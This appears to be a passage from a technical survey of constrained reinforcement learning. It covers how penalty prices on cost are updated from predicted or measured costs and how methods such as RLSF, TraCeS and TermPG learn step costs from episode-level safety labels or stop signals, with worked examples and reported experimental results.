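One option is to stop relying on the uncertainty estimate where there are no data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined run when it reaches such a region and applies the largest possible penalty. CAP's visit counts have a similar effect in small environments, because they give rarely tried actions a large penalty whatever the model predicts. Both approaches can prevent harm in unfamiliar places, but they make it harder for the agent to discover that a place is safe.

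Neither approach helps if the agent visits a harmful place often and the cost model wrongly predicts 0 there. Suppose a shortcut has a true cost of 1, the limit is 0.5, and CAP's κ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. Each trip raises κ by 0.05, and the penalty is κ divided by the square root of the number of visits. After n trips the penalty is 0.05√n, so the shortcut's estimated cost stays within the limit for about 100 trips. By then κ is 5, and a harmless road stays within the limit only if the agent has driven it at least 100 times too.

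Even this slow correction depends on reports of the real cost. Without them, the measured cost is 0 and κ never rises. Every visit adds another example labelled harmless, so the ensemble's predictions agree more closely on the wrong answer.

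## What can feedback on the total cost of past episodes repair?

Most agents use the total cost of an episode to adjust a single number, the weight they give to predicted costs. This can make up for a model that underestimates all costs by a similar proportion, because raising the weight has the same effect as scaling up every predicted cost. Adjusting the weight cannot help if the model predicts the same cost for a harmful action as for a harmless one.

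### Predicted cost or measured cost

If the agent adjusts the penalty weight using predicted cost, the weight stops rising once predicted cost falls to the limit. The real cost then still exceeds the limit by the amount the model underestimates it. With the shortfall of about a third that Shmueli and Shperberg measured, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 has a real cost of about 37.5.

If the penalty weight on cost is updated using measured costs, it keeps rising for as long as real episodes exceed the limit on average. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that if the weight settles, the real average cost meets the limit, whatever the size or direction of the model's error. The average cost is exactly at the limit if the settled weight is above zero, and at or below the limit if it is zero. However, the weight is not guaranteed to settle.

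Recent systems still use predicted cost to set the penalty for unsafe behavior. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies in a world model, raises the penalty when the average estimated cost of a batch of episodes is above the limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) bases the penalty on how far the cost critic's estimate is above a strict threshold of 0.1. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.05, the estimate does not raise the penalty, however high the real cost is.

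Other systems combine the two signals. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) starts from the measured excess over the cost limit and adds a score from a vision-language model, an AI model that compares images with text. The score can raise the penalty multiplier when the scene looks unsafe, even if the measured cost is low. But it also changes the real cost at which the multiplier settles. If the weighted score is 5 below its reference level, that cost is 5 above the limit.

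The rule for updating the penalty weight on cost also matters. In an experiment where the costs changed during training, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raised the weight by 0.01 after every episode that broke the limit and lowered it by 0.01 after every episode that stayed within it. Under this rule, the weight levels off when half the episodes break the limit, however large the violations are. For the average cost to settle at the limit, the weight has to change in proportion to how far each episode's cost is above or below it.

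### The short cut with a wrong cost model

The agent again chooses between the safe road and the short cut, which has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0, and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. The agent updates the multiplier from measured cost, and the step size is now 0.5, so each trip by the short cut raises the multiplier by 0.5. If the two routes tie, the agent takes the short cut.

At price β, the agent values the short cut at 1 − β × predicted cost. The number of violations before it stops depends on the prediction:

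| Predicted cost of the short cut | Price needed to stop the agent | Violations before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | above 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | above 3.33 | 7 |
| 0.1 | above 10 | 21 |
| 0 | none is high enough | it never stops |

With a correct cost model, the third violation raises the price to 1.5, and the agent switches to the road. With a predicted cost of 0.3, the short cut is still worth 0.1 after six violations, when the price is 3. The seventh violation raises the price to 3.5, which makes the short cut worth −0.05, so the agent switches then. Feedback on measured cost makes up for the underestimate, but the agent commits four more violations than it would with a correct model.

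The last row is a counterexample that Shmueli and Shperberg published in October 2026. When the predicted cost is 0, the penalty is also 0, however large the multiplier. After 100 violations the multiplier is 50, but the short cut is still worth 1. The measured cost shows that something is wrong, but the agent compares its actions by their predicted costs, which are equal.

If the price updates used predicted cost instead, a prediction of 0.3 would raise the price by only 0.15 per trip, and the agent would stop only after 23 violations. If the limit were 0.5, the predicted cost would be below it, so the price would never rise and the agent would take the short cut every time, at twice the permitted cost. With measured cost, the price would hover around 3.33 and the agent would take the short cut in half its episodes, which meets the limit.

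Some algorithms avoid the extra violations that a uniform underestimate causes. Shmueli and Shperberg rescale the cost advantages in each training batch to a standard deviation of 1. A cost advantage measures how much more cost an action leads to than the critic expected. After rescaling, predicted costs of 0 and 0.3 have the same effect on the policy as costs of 0 and 1. But if both predictions are 0, there is no difference to enlarge. Rescaling also doesn't correct a model that underestimates costs more in some states than in others.

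### When the limit holds but the policy is poor

A cost penalty can bring the average cost down to the limit and still leave the agent with a bad policy. Suppose the agent can also choose between two shortcuts, an alley and a bridge, each with a reward of 1. The alley has a real cost of 1 and a predicted cost of 0.2, while the bridge has a real cost of 0.2 and a predicted cost of 0.4. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy is to take the bridge every time, for a reward of 1 per episode.

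The agent never takes the bridge, because the alley looks better at every price above zero. When the price rises above 5, the agent switches from the alley to the road. The price then stays near 5, and the agent takes the alley in one episode out of five. Its average cost is 0.2, as required, but its average reward is only 0.2.

The agent cannot detect this mistake from the total cost per episode. The total measures the harm from its current mix of routes, but the penalty weight changes the value of both short cuts according to their predicted costs. To choose the bridge, the agent needs a better cost prediction for at least one of them.

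### A bound on the average excess

Shmueli and Shperberg also prove a bound that holds whether or not the price settles. Each update changes the price by at least the step size times the episode's cost above the limit. The change can be larger only because the price cannot fall below zero. Adding up the updates over K episodes gives

average of (measured cost − d) ≤ (β_K − β_0) / (α × K),

where d is the limit, β_0 and β_K are the first and last prices, and α is the total step size per episode.

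In the example with a predicted cost of 0.3, the price rises from 0 to 3.5 with a step size of 0.5, so the total excess is at most 3.5/0.5 = 7. The average excess is then at most 0.07 over 100 episodes and 0.007 over 1,000. More generally, the long-run average cost meets the limit if the price grows more slowly than the number of episodes. With a predicted cost of 0, the price after K episodes is 0.5K, so the bound on the average excess stays at 1.

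The bound does not limit the number of violations in advance, because nobody knows how large the penalty on cost will have to become. It also doesn't show that training converges. Because the bound concerns the average, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this cancel safety, and contrasts it with a stricter measure that adds up only the violations.

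One of Shmueli and Shperberg's own tests shows that the average cost per episode can be within the limit even when the total excess is large. A simulated four-legged robot, controlled by two agents, had a cost limit of 25 per episode. Its total cost over the first million steps was roughly 23,000. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the average was at most about 23. Yet the episodes above the limit exceeded it by about 14,500 in total. Most of this excess came between 600,000 and 900,000 steps, while the price was still rising.

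When episodes run in parallel, short battles are reported first. A team that loses all its soldiers may finish early, so the order of the reports can distort the average. With the four parallel workers that Shmueli and Shperberg used, the total expected distortion is at most six times the highest possible episode cost, however long training lasts, so its effect on the average fades over time.

### The comparison in StarCraft

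Shmueli and Shperberg compared six rules for setting the penalty per unit of cost on the StarCraft map 8m, where each side has eight soldiers, with a cost limit of 0. They did three training runs of 100,000 steps for each rule. The table gives averages over the last 5,000 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Price of cost | Cost per battle | Battles won | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
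| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 63% | 0 |
| Driven by predicted cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Driven by measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 95% | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 97% | 1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 ± 0.00 | 0% | 5 |
| Measured cost, PID rule | 8.00 ± 0.00 | 0% | 8.28 |

A moderate penalty reduced the cost and increased the number of wins, but a penalty of 5 was too high. No rule met the cost limit.

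It is unclear whether the price driven by predicted cost and the price driven by measured cost led to different results. The difference is 0.44 soldiers per battle, with a standard error of about 0.35, and is about the same as the standard deviation between runs of either rule. It is also unclear whether a fixed price of 1 was better than the price driven by measured cost, because that difference is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.27.

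The final prices did differ clearly, at 0.54 with measured cost and 0.22 with predicted cost (standard deviation 0.02 or less), so measured cost raised the price faster. Underestimation is probably not the only reason. The predictions start from recorded moments, many partway through a battle, so they leave out soldiers who are already dead.

A limit of 0 is also a poor test of the main argument for measured cost. Predicted and measured cost are both above 0 in this battle, so both rules keep raising the penalty weight, but at different speeds. To show that the two weights settle at different values, an experiment needs a limit that the agents can meet.

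Shmueli and Shperberg ran such a test with the simulated two-legged robot. With a limit of 25, the runs that used measured cost to adjust the penalty on cost ended at an average cost of 16.6 ± 2.0. The runs that used predicted cost ended at 87.0 ± 75.0, and only one of the three met the limit. This fits the theory, but the spread is very large. With a limit of 5, the averages were 18.2 ± 15.9 for measured cost and 29.1 ± 48.0 for predicted cost, but two of the three runs with predicted cost met the limit, compared with one of the three with measured cost.

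The robot test may also compare costs on different scales. A steady cost of 0.05 per step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps, twice the limit of 25, but its discounted total at γ = 0.99 is only 5. If a rule compares the discounted prediction directly with a limit for the whole episode, the penalty weight on cost will stay too low even when the model is perfect. Huang and colleagues also use predicted cost to adjust this weight when they train a policy in imagination, but with a different step rule, so these results do not measure how well their method works.

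### How fast should the price rise?

Shmueli and Shperberg argue that their agents missed tight limits partly because the price rose too slowly. In StarCraft, each unit of cost above the limit raised the price by 0.00004. At a limit of 0, the price never falls, so its final value gives the total cost since updates began. A price of 0.54 corresponds to a total cost of about 13,500, and a price of 1 would have required 25,000.

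This is worse on maps with fewer soldiers, because the team can lose less in each battle. After 100,000 steps, the price had reached only 0.13 on a map with three soldiers on each side and 0.025 on a map with two soldiers against a single enemy.

When the two-legged robot had a cost limit of 5, adjusting the penalty weight based on measured cost left the robot's cost at 3.6 times the limit. With a higher weight, fixed at 1, all six runs met the limit and earned about the same reward. The cost predictions, though too low, were therefore good enough to keep the robot within the limit.

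Starting the learned penalty weight at 1 instead of near 0 reduced the average cost to 4.0, although one of the three runs still broke the limit. A step size ten times larger reduced it to 4.6 but also cut reward by 25%. Under the looser limit of 25, which the robot already met, the larger step size cut reward by 55%. On one of the four-legged robots, it did not reduce the cost at all.

The penalty weight on cost can also rise too fast. In StarCraft, the PID rule adds the current excess cost directly to this weight. An early battle with a cost of 8 raised the weight to about 8 within the first 600 steps, before the model had learned the task. The agents then learned to avoid combat. But a battle that runs out of time with enemies alive also has a cost of 8, because the surviving enemies count toward it. The measured cost, though correct throughout, therefore kept the weight at the level that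 had led the agents to avoid combat.

When the cost model is accurate and the limit is within reach, the price can behave as intended. With the two-legged robot and a limit of 25, cost exceeded the limit early in training and the price climbed to 0.64. Cost fell below the limit at around 400,000 steps, and the price then declined and levelled off, but average cost rose above the limit again at around 800,000 steps before falling back.

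### Changing the price after training

The price can also change after training has ended. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier episodes, while its weights stay fixed. After each episode, their method updates the price from the measured cost. It then multiplies the probability of each action by

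exp(−price × predicted cost)

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the network would choose the road and the short cut equally often. If it correctly predicts a cost of 1 for the short cut, a price of 3 reduces the short cut's probability from 50% to about 5%. If it predicts a cost of 0.3, the same price reduces the probability only to 29%. If it predicts a cost of 0, the probability stays at 50% at every price.

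Kwon and colleagues prove a general rule behind these numbers. In a given situation, raising the price lowers the average predicted cost at a rate equal to the variance of predicted cost across the policy's actions. If every action has the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and the price has no effect. This zero-variance case extends the blind cost model from two actions to any number.

The theorem covers only predicted cost. Real cost can still rise, because different actions lead to different situations, and this cost model predicts only the next step. Kwon and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks and compared it with the same network at a price of 0. Adjusting the price reduced the average cost in four tasks and the share of episodes that broke the limit in all five.

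The exception was a four-legged robot that had to discover a hidden speed limit. The share of episodes over the cost limit fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Episodes that broke the limit therefore exceeded it by about 12 on average, up from about 7. Average cost also rose. The higher penalty made this robot safer only if many small violations are worse than fewer large ones.

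### Correcting the cost of a particular place

A single price applies to everything the agent does, so a mistake in one place can affect its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the agent with the blind cost model can also overtake a parked van in each episode, for a reward of 0.5. Overtaking is harmless, but the model predicts a cost of 0.05. After 21 trips by the short cut, the price is 10.5 and overtaking is worth −0.025, so the agent stops overtaking but keeps taking the short cut. CAP's κ is also a single number for the whole environment, although it has most effect on actions the agent has rarely tried.

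An alternative is to record where the predictions were wrong and correct them there. McKinnon and Schoellig did this in *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error* (2020) for a wheeled robot that repeatedly drove the same outdoor path. Their cost penalizes straying from the path or from the planned heading and speed, so it measures poor driving, not harm.

Ten times a second, the robot planned its next three seconds and predicted the cost of each step. After driving that stretch, it compared the predictions with the costs it had actually incurred:

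actual cost = predicted cost + prediction error.

It stored each error with the position on the path, the run number and the speed. On later runs, it estimated the error for each planned speed and added that estimate to the predicted cost. If the model had underestimated the cost of driving fast over a bump, this correction raised the predicted cost of driving fast there without affecting the rest of the path.

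Because the correction adds to the predicted cost, it also works when the prediction is 0. In the short-cut example, the first trip would reveal an error of 1 and raise the predicted cost from 0 to 1. The penalty, which is the predicted cost multiplied by a weight, would then no longer be stuck at 0, and the agent would stop after three violations, as it does with a correct cost model.

McKinnon and Schoellig tested the method on a 73-metre course with a bumpy section and a sharp turn, where the robot skidded. They compared three versions over six runs. One updated only its model of how the robot moves, one corrected only the predicted cost, and one did both. Updating only the motion model did not reduce the total cost of a lap. Correcting only the predicted cost reduced the total within three runs, and doing both reduced it after one. The robot's main change was to slow down at the bumps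 and the turn.

Adding the cost correction to the motion model updates also improved the robot's predictions, cutting the average error by 50% for speed and 46% for turning rate. The correction made the robot avoid fast driving where its motion model was poor, which kept it in conditions the model could predict.

A stored correction can become wrong when conditions change. To test this, McKinnon and Schoellig added and removed 133 kg of gravel over 15 runs. The load increased the prediction errors in the sharp turn. The robot therefore compared its most recent errors with those from earlier runs and gave more weight to runs with similar errors. It usually picked out runs with the same load, without any direct information about the gravel. Once the robot had driven both with and without the load, this weighting consistently gave a lower cost than treating all earlier runs alike.

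This approach applies to fewer problems than a cost penalty does. The robot drove the same path each time, so it could look up earlier errors by position. An agent that rarely returns to the same state would need another way to judge which states are similar, and, as with a memory of danger, misleading resemblances could cause mistakes. The engineers also had to know that the errors would depend on speed. And the robot had to drive each section badly at least once before it could correct the prediction, which is acceptable if the result is a wobble but not if it is a collision.

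The method also needs the actual cost of every step. A single total for each lap would have shown that the robot's predictions were too low, but not whether it should slow down at the bumps or at the turn.

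## What is lost when costs are reported only at the end of an episode?

When costs are reported only at the end of an episode, the agent learns how much harm it did, or at least whether it did any, but not which steps caused it. The total is enough to adjust how heavily the agent weighs cost against reward. Correcting the cost model also requires working out which steps were responsible, a problem known as credit assignment. Several methods solve it well enough to train policies that mostly stay within a cost limit, but they can attribute cost to harmless steps that often occur alongside harmful ones.

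### How much an episode label reveals

Suppose an agent drives through a town with ten streets, each with a fixed but unknown cost. If the agent learns the cost of every step, one drive through all ten streets reveals every cost. If it learns only the total for each drive, it needs at least ten drives that combine the streets in different ways. If two streets always occur together, it can never tell from the totals which one is costly. A label of only "safe" or "unsafe" provides even less information than a total.

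Theoretical work on rewards, where the same problem arises, shows that agents can learn from feedback given once per episode, but that such feedback can make learning harder. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can learn from a single good-or-bad label per episode if the labels follow a formula of a known type with unknown parameters. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that episode labels are not inherently harder to learn from than step labels, provided that the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that compressing an episode into one number can make learning harder. Its hardest case has only two actions and no randomness in the environment, so the extra difficulty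 cannot come from exploring or from learning where actions lead.

### Giving every step its segment's label

Chirra and colleagues developed a method for learning costs called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). The method cuts each episode into segments of equal length, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the whole episode.

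The direct way to learn from these labels is to estimate how likely each step is to be safe, multiply the estimates, and fit the product to the segment's label. But over 1,000 steps, even estimates of 0.99 per step multiply to only about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the training updates quickly vanished or exploded.

RLSF therefore uses a simpler rule, in which each step inherits the label of its segment. The cost model then learns to classify single steps, and its best estimate is

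P(safe) = G / (G + B),

where G and B count how often the same state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The cost model assigns a cost of 1 if this score is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

A harmful step makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so its score is 0 and the cost model correctly marks it as unsafe. But a harmless step, such as passing a parked car, might occur in 4 safe segments and in 6 that are unsafe because of something else. Its score is then 4/10 = 0.4, so the cost model wrongly marks it as unsafe.

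Despite such mistakes, using episode labels this way can correct an error that a larger penalty weight on cost cannot. Suppose the cost model predicts 0 for a harmful shortcut, and the evaluator marks every episode with the shortcut as unsafe. The shortcut's score falls to 0 and its predicted cost rises to 1, so the penalty weight starts to have an effect.

### Why the errors make the agent too cautious

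If the labels are correct, RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to every harmful step, but also to some harmless ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy's predicted cost exceeds its true cost by the expected discounted number of harmless steps that the cost model wrongly marks as harmful. Any policy whose predicted cost is within the limit therefore also has a true cost within the limit, but the agent may avoid useful, harmless actions.

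Longer segments make this worse. Suppose a segment contains a given harmless step, and each of its other steps has an independent 1% chance of being harmful. With segments of 50 steps, 61% of those containing the harmless step are safe. With segments of 70 steps, just under half are safe, so the cost model marks every harmless step as unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues expect more data to reduce the error, but it will do so only if a larger share of the segments containing the harmless step are safe. If the step occurs in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones, its score is still 0.4. An agent that avoids the step won't collect the safe segments needed to raise the score. Only labels for individual steps are certain to remove the error, because a harmless step then no longer shares its label with a harmful one.

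Chirra and colleagues saw signs of this trap when they kept only the feedback from about the last two rounds of data collection. The policies became too cautious, and the researchers suggest that the cost model had become less accurate by forgetting earlier labels.

The safety guarantee assumes that every state and action occurs in the labelled data. For any that doesn't, G and B are both 0, the score is undefined, and the neural network's output is an extrapolation from other data. The proof also requires the cost model to match the scores exactly, and the labels to be correct.

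Occasional labelling mistakes may not matter much. If the evaluator misses one unsafe segment in five at random, the estimated probability that a harmful step is safe is about 0.2, so the cost model still marks it as unsafe. But if the evaluator misses a particular harm more than half the time, perhaps because its consequences appear only later, the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for it.

*SafeMIL* (2025) reduces the effect of wrongly labelled segments by comparing groups of segments. A segment from a rejected episode may be harmless, but a large enough group of such segments should have a higher average cost than a group from unlabelled episodes. The cost model learns from this difference, so it does not have to treat every segment of a rejected episode as harmful.

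### How well RLSF worked

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost function supplied the labels, so the experiments did not test the effect of human labeling mistakes.

In seven of the benchmark tasks, simulated robots had to stay within a permitted area or below a speed limit, and each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. A two-legged robot trained with RLSF earned 94% of the reward of the best agent trained on the true cost, and broke the speed limit in 0.05% of steps. A car that had to circle without crossing a boundary did less well, earning 65% of the reward and crossing the boundary in 0.5% of steps. These figures compare RLSF's average over six runs with the single best run of the method trained on the true cost, so they understate how close RLSF came.

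The other four benchmark tasks and the driving scenarios used step labels. In the benchmark tasks, robots touched small obstacles so briefly that a label for a long segment did little to identify the cause. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in one of these tasks, the cost model overestimated costs far more and performance dropped. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe.

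Labelling every step took far more feedback than labelling whole episodes. In one navigation task, the script labelled an average of 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. The two-legged robot task needed only about 4,200 labels, one per episode. Episode labels worked where harm depended on a simple feature such as speed or position, but the tasks with brief collisions needed more feedback than any person could give.

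Chirra and colleagues tried raising the cost limit by a constant to make agents less cautious. If wrongly marked steps add a false cost of 5 per episode and the true limit is 20, the agent could safely aim for a predicted cost of 25. Larger additions improved performance in the circling task with the car. However, nobody knows the false cost in advance, and it depends on the policy. A policy that avoids the wrongly marked steps has no false cost, so the raised limit would let it reach a true cost of 25.

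RLSF also limits how many episodes the evaluator sees. It converts each state to a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and treats a state as novel if no labelled episode contains its code. The evaluator sees only episodes with enough novel states, so requests for feedback decline as the agent encounters fewer new states. With about 1,950 labelled episodes, this rule worked better than choosing 2,000 episodes at random or the 2,000 about which the cost model was least certain. But a mistake in the cost model about a familiar state does not trigger a new request.

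### Splitting the blame into factors

A later method, TraCeS, returns to the product that RLSF had avoided. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a neural network that reads an episode step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to a given step is the predicted probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule. For example, an episode of four steps might receive

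0.99 × 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.19.

The third step is assigned most of the blame because it reduces the probability to a fifth of what it was. To keep training stable over long episodes, the method adds the logarithms of the factors and limits each logarithm to a minimum of −7.

The network learns from labels that mark each episode as accepted or rejected. Training on an accepted episode pushes the factors of all its steps towards 1. For a rejected episode, the product of the factors has to be low, but one low factor is enough. Steps that also occur in accepted episodes therefore tend to keep factors near 1, while steps that occur mainly in rejected episodes tend to get the low factors.

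This can avoid RLSF's mistake with the harmless step that appears in 4 safe and 6 unsafe segments. Suppose the same harmful step occurs in all six unsafe segments and in none of the safe ones. A factor near 0 for the harmful step and 1 for the harmless one then fits all ten labels. If the two steps always occurred together, it would be impossible to tell from the labels which one was harmful. Low and colleagues accordingly describe the factors as a useful signal for training a policy and do not claim that these factors recover the true costs.

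The method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation. If an evaluator accepts the first 20 steps of an episode but rejects the first 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40. The method suits a total cost that can only grow, but it cannot represent an evaluator who forgives a driver for drifting out of a lane once the car returns, because no later factor can raise the probability again.

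Neither the cost function nor the cost limit has to be known. In the experiments, a script accepted an episode if its total cost was at most 25. The blame tended to peak around the step at which the total passed 25, although each earlier violation had cost just as much. The network thus learned where behaviour became unacceptable rather than the cost of each step.

### From factors to a cost limit

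To train a policy, Low and colleagues turn each factor into a cost:

cost of a step = −ln(factor).

In the example above, the third step has a cost of 1.61 and the other three have a combined cost of 0.06. If the designer wants at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost per episode is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Any standard method for training under a cost limit can then use these costs.

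This limit is slightly stricter than the 90% target. Suppose the network assigns 19 of 20 episodes a probability of 1 of being acceptable and assigns the last a probability of 0.1. The average probability is 95.5%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 2.3/20 = 0.115, which is above the limit. The stricter limit helps only if the predicted probabilities are roughly accurate, because a harmful episode with a predicted probability of 1 still has a predicted cost of 0.

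### Results, and the effect of fewer labels

On all 12 tasks with simulated robots, TraCeS brought the average cost over eight runs below the limit of 25, to between 11.3 and 24.7. Individual runs could still exceed the limit. A simpler network, trained to learn the cost and the limit separately, exceeded the limit in seven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in five, although it had access to the true costs.

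Low and colleagues could also run RLSF on eight of the tasks. Its average cost was below 6 in five of them, which fits its tendency towards caution. With a four-legged robot, this caution came with less reward than TraCeS earned (2,221 compared with 2,885). With a two-legged robot, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS (2,798 compared with 2,211) at almost no cost, but it used more than twice as many labelled episodes. In one circling task, RLSF's average cost was 33.8. This need not contradict its guarantee. RLSF's rule is that a single unsafe step makes a segment unsafe, and the labels did not follow this rule if they were the same ones TraCeS received, which count behaviour as safe until the total harm passes 25.

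In the main results, the script labelled the episode so far every 5 or 20 steps, rather than only once at the end. With a label every 20 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps had 50 labels. A person would only have to mark the stretch in which the violation happened, rather than give 50 separate answers. Both methods also started from models trained on recorded episodes, which are not included in the counts of labelled episodes. Without this pretraining, TraCeS still kept the average cost below 25 in the four tasks that Low and colleagues tried, but earned less reward.

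*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a study of processes with many stages, treats labels at regular intervals as a compromise between a label for every step and a single label at the end. Low and colleagues measured the effect of longer intervals. The table gives the average cost per episode, again with a limit of 25. They used 1,000 labelled episodes for the first three columns and 5,000 for the last.

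| Simulated robot | Label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged (Ant) | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | not tested |
| Two-legged (Walker2d) | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 | not tested |

How much is lost depends on the task. The four-legged robot did about as well with one label per episode as with 50. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, a single label per episode doubled the average cost to 50.8, even with five times as many labelled episodes, and reward fell from 2,086 to 1,530. That average cost is uncertain because the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Low and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah earns its highest rewards close to the limit, where small errors in assigning blame matter more.

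Wrong labels also affected some tasks more than others. Low and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the labels, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. With 10% wrong labels, average cost stayed below the limit of 25 in three of four tasks. The hopping robot exceeded the limit with only 5% wrong labels, at an average cost of 33.9, and reached 49.0 with 20%. In a task where a four-legged robot ran between two boundaries, cost hardly changed, but reward fell from 494 to 310 as the share of wrong labels rose to 20%. Unreliable feedback may make agents trained with this method either cause more harm or act more cautiously.

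Low and colleagues also ran a small study in which a human evaluator judged whether the HalfCheetah robot fell over within 150 steps. The robot received no other reward, and each method had 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs. The robot stayed upright in 67% of test episodes with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler network. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, so TraCeS's lead over RLSF is five episodes and could easily be chance.

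### When the only signal is that someone stops the agent

A passenger who dislikes a car's driving may give no label at all and simply end the trip. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a supervisor who keeps a running total of hidden costs. At each step, the chance that the supervisor stops the agent is

σ(total cost so far − b),

where σ is the logistic function and b measures the supervisor's patience. Unlike in TraCeS, a cost can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

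The agent learns something even when nobody stops it, because every step that the supervisor lets pass is evidence that the total cost is still low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this feedback is enough to learn the cost of each action in each state. The error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

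Learning is slowest when the chance of being stopped is close to 0 or 1. Suppose b is 5. At a total cost of 0, one more unit raises the chance of being stopped from 0.7% to 1.8%. At 5, it raises the chance from 50% to 73%, which is much easier to detect. At 8, the chance rises only from 95% to 98%. The agent therefore learns little about small harms from a very patient supervisor, or about the latest harm from one who has already lost patience.

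In the practical method TermPG, three neural networks estimate costs from stretches of driving that did or did not end in a stop. The agent uses the lowest of the three estimates, which encourages it to try actions whose cost is uncertain. The opposite, more cautious approach is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. Using the lowest estimate suits settings where someone can stop the agent before serious harm occurs, but it would be dangerous where the first mistake is already disastrous.

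Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game where the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. TermPG earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.9 for an agent that received a fixed penalty whenever the passenger stopped the car. In another version, five people watched recorded driving and stopped the recording in cases of "continual discomfort", giving 512 examples. A model trained on these examples then simulated the passenger. TermPG earned 8.3 and the agent with the fixed penalty earned 7.4, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. A variant of TermPG that also subtracted the estimated cost from the reward earned 11.8.

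These scores measure reward, and the agent has no separate cost limit. Being stopped penalizes the agent only by preventing it from earning more reward. If it can earn enough before the passenger loses patience, it has no incentive to drive more gently.

### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

Stop signals can also help an agent that learns only from recordings, when nobody is available to answer further questions. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts with episodes that a monitor stops at the first unsafe step. A stopped episode has a cost of 1, assigned to its last step, and any other episode has a cost of 0. After each step of an episode, a neural network predicts the episode's total cost. The step's new cost is how much it raises that prediction.

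Suppose the predictions for a stopped episode of four steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90. The first three steps receive costs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60. The last receives 0.20 for the rise in the prediction, plus the remaining 0.10 between the final prediction and 1, so the costs add up to 1. In an episode that comes close to an accident but ends safely, the prediction rises and then falls, so some steps receive negative costs and the total is 0.

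Spreading the costs does not change their totals, so Gelo and colleagues can prove that the same policies meet the limit before and after, however poor the network's predictions are. The proof uses undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.61, so the two problems are no longer identical. Even when the total is correct, the network may assign the cost to the wrong step.

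Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving, where coming too close to another vehicle was unsafe, and on a robot arm that had to avoid a hazardous region. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold. On the highway, they found no statistically significant loss of reward compared with an agent that ignored cost, though with so few runs they could have missed a moderate loss. They also introduced labeling errors by moving the stop signals by up to 15 steps and by reversing the labels of 20% of the episodes. These errors affected the method less than they affected two alternatives, one of which trained directly on the stop signals.

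The network learns which steps tend to come before a violation, but these may not be the steps that cause it. If drivers in the recordings often brake hard just before a collision, the prediction may rise when they brake, and braking then receives a cost. An agent trained on these costs could learn to avoid braking, even when braking would reduce the harm.

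## When is late feedback better than an immediate judgement?

Some costs can be measured only after a delay, so an agent can either wait for the measurement or learn from an early judgement, which is a guess. For example, a customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation is guessing whether the television will suit them, but a month later they will know. Waiting is better when the early judgement is wrong in a way that the agent can learn to exploit. However, the agent keeps acting while it waits, and may keep causing harm.

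### The price of waiting

In the example of the road and the short cut, with a correct cost model and a cost limit of 0, each report of a trip by the short cut raises the penalty on cost by 0.5. If the reports are immediate, the agent stops after three trips. If each report arrives ten episodes late, the third arrives after the thirteenth episode, so the agent takes the short cut 13 times. Late reports are still better than mistaken immediate judgements, because if an evaluator sees no harm in any of the trips, the penalty never rises and the agent never stops.

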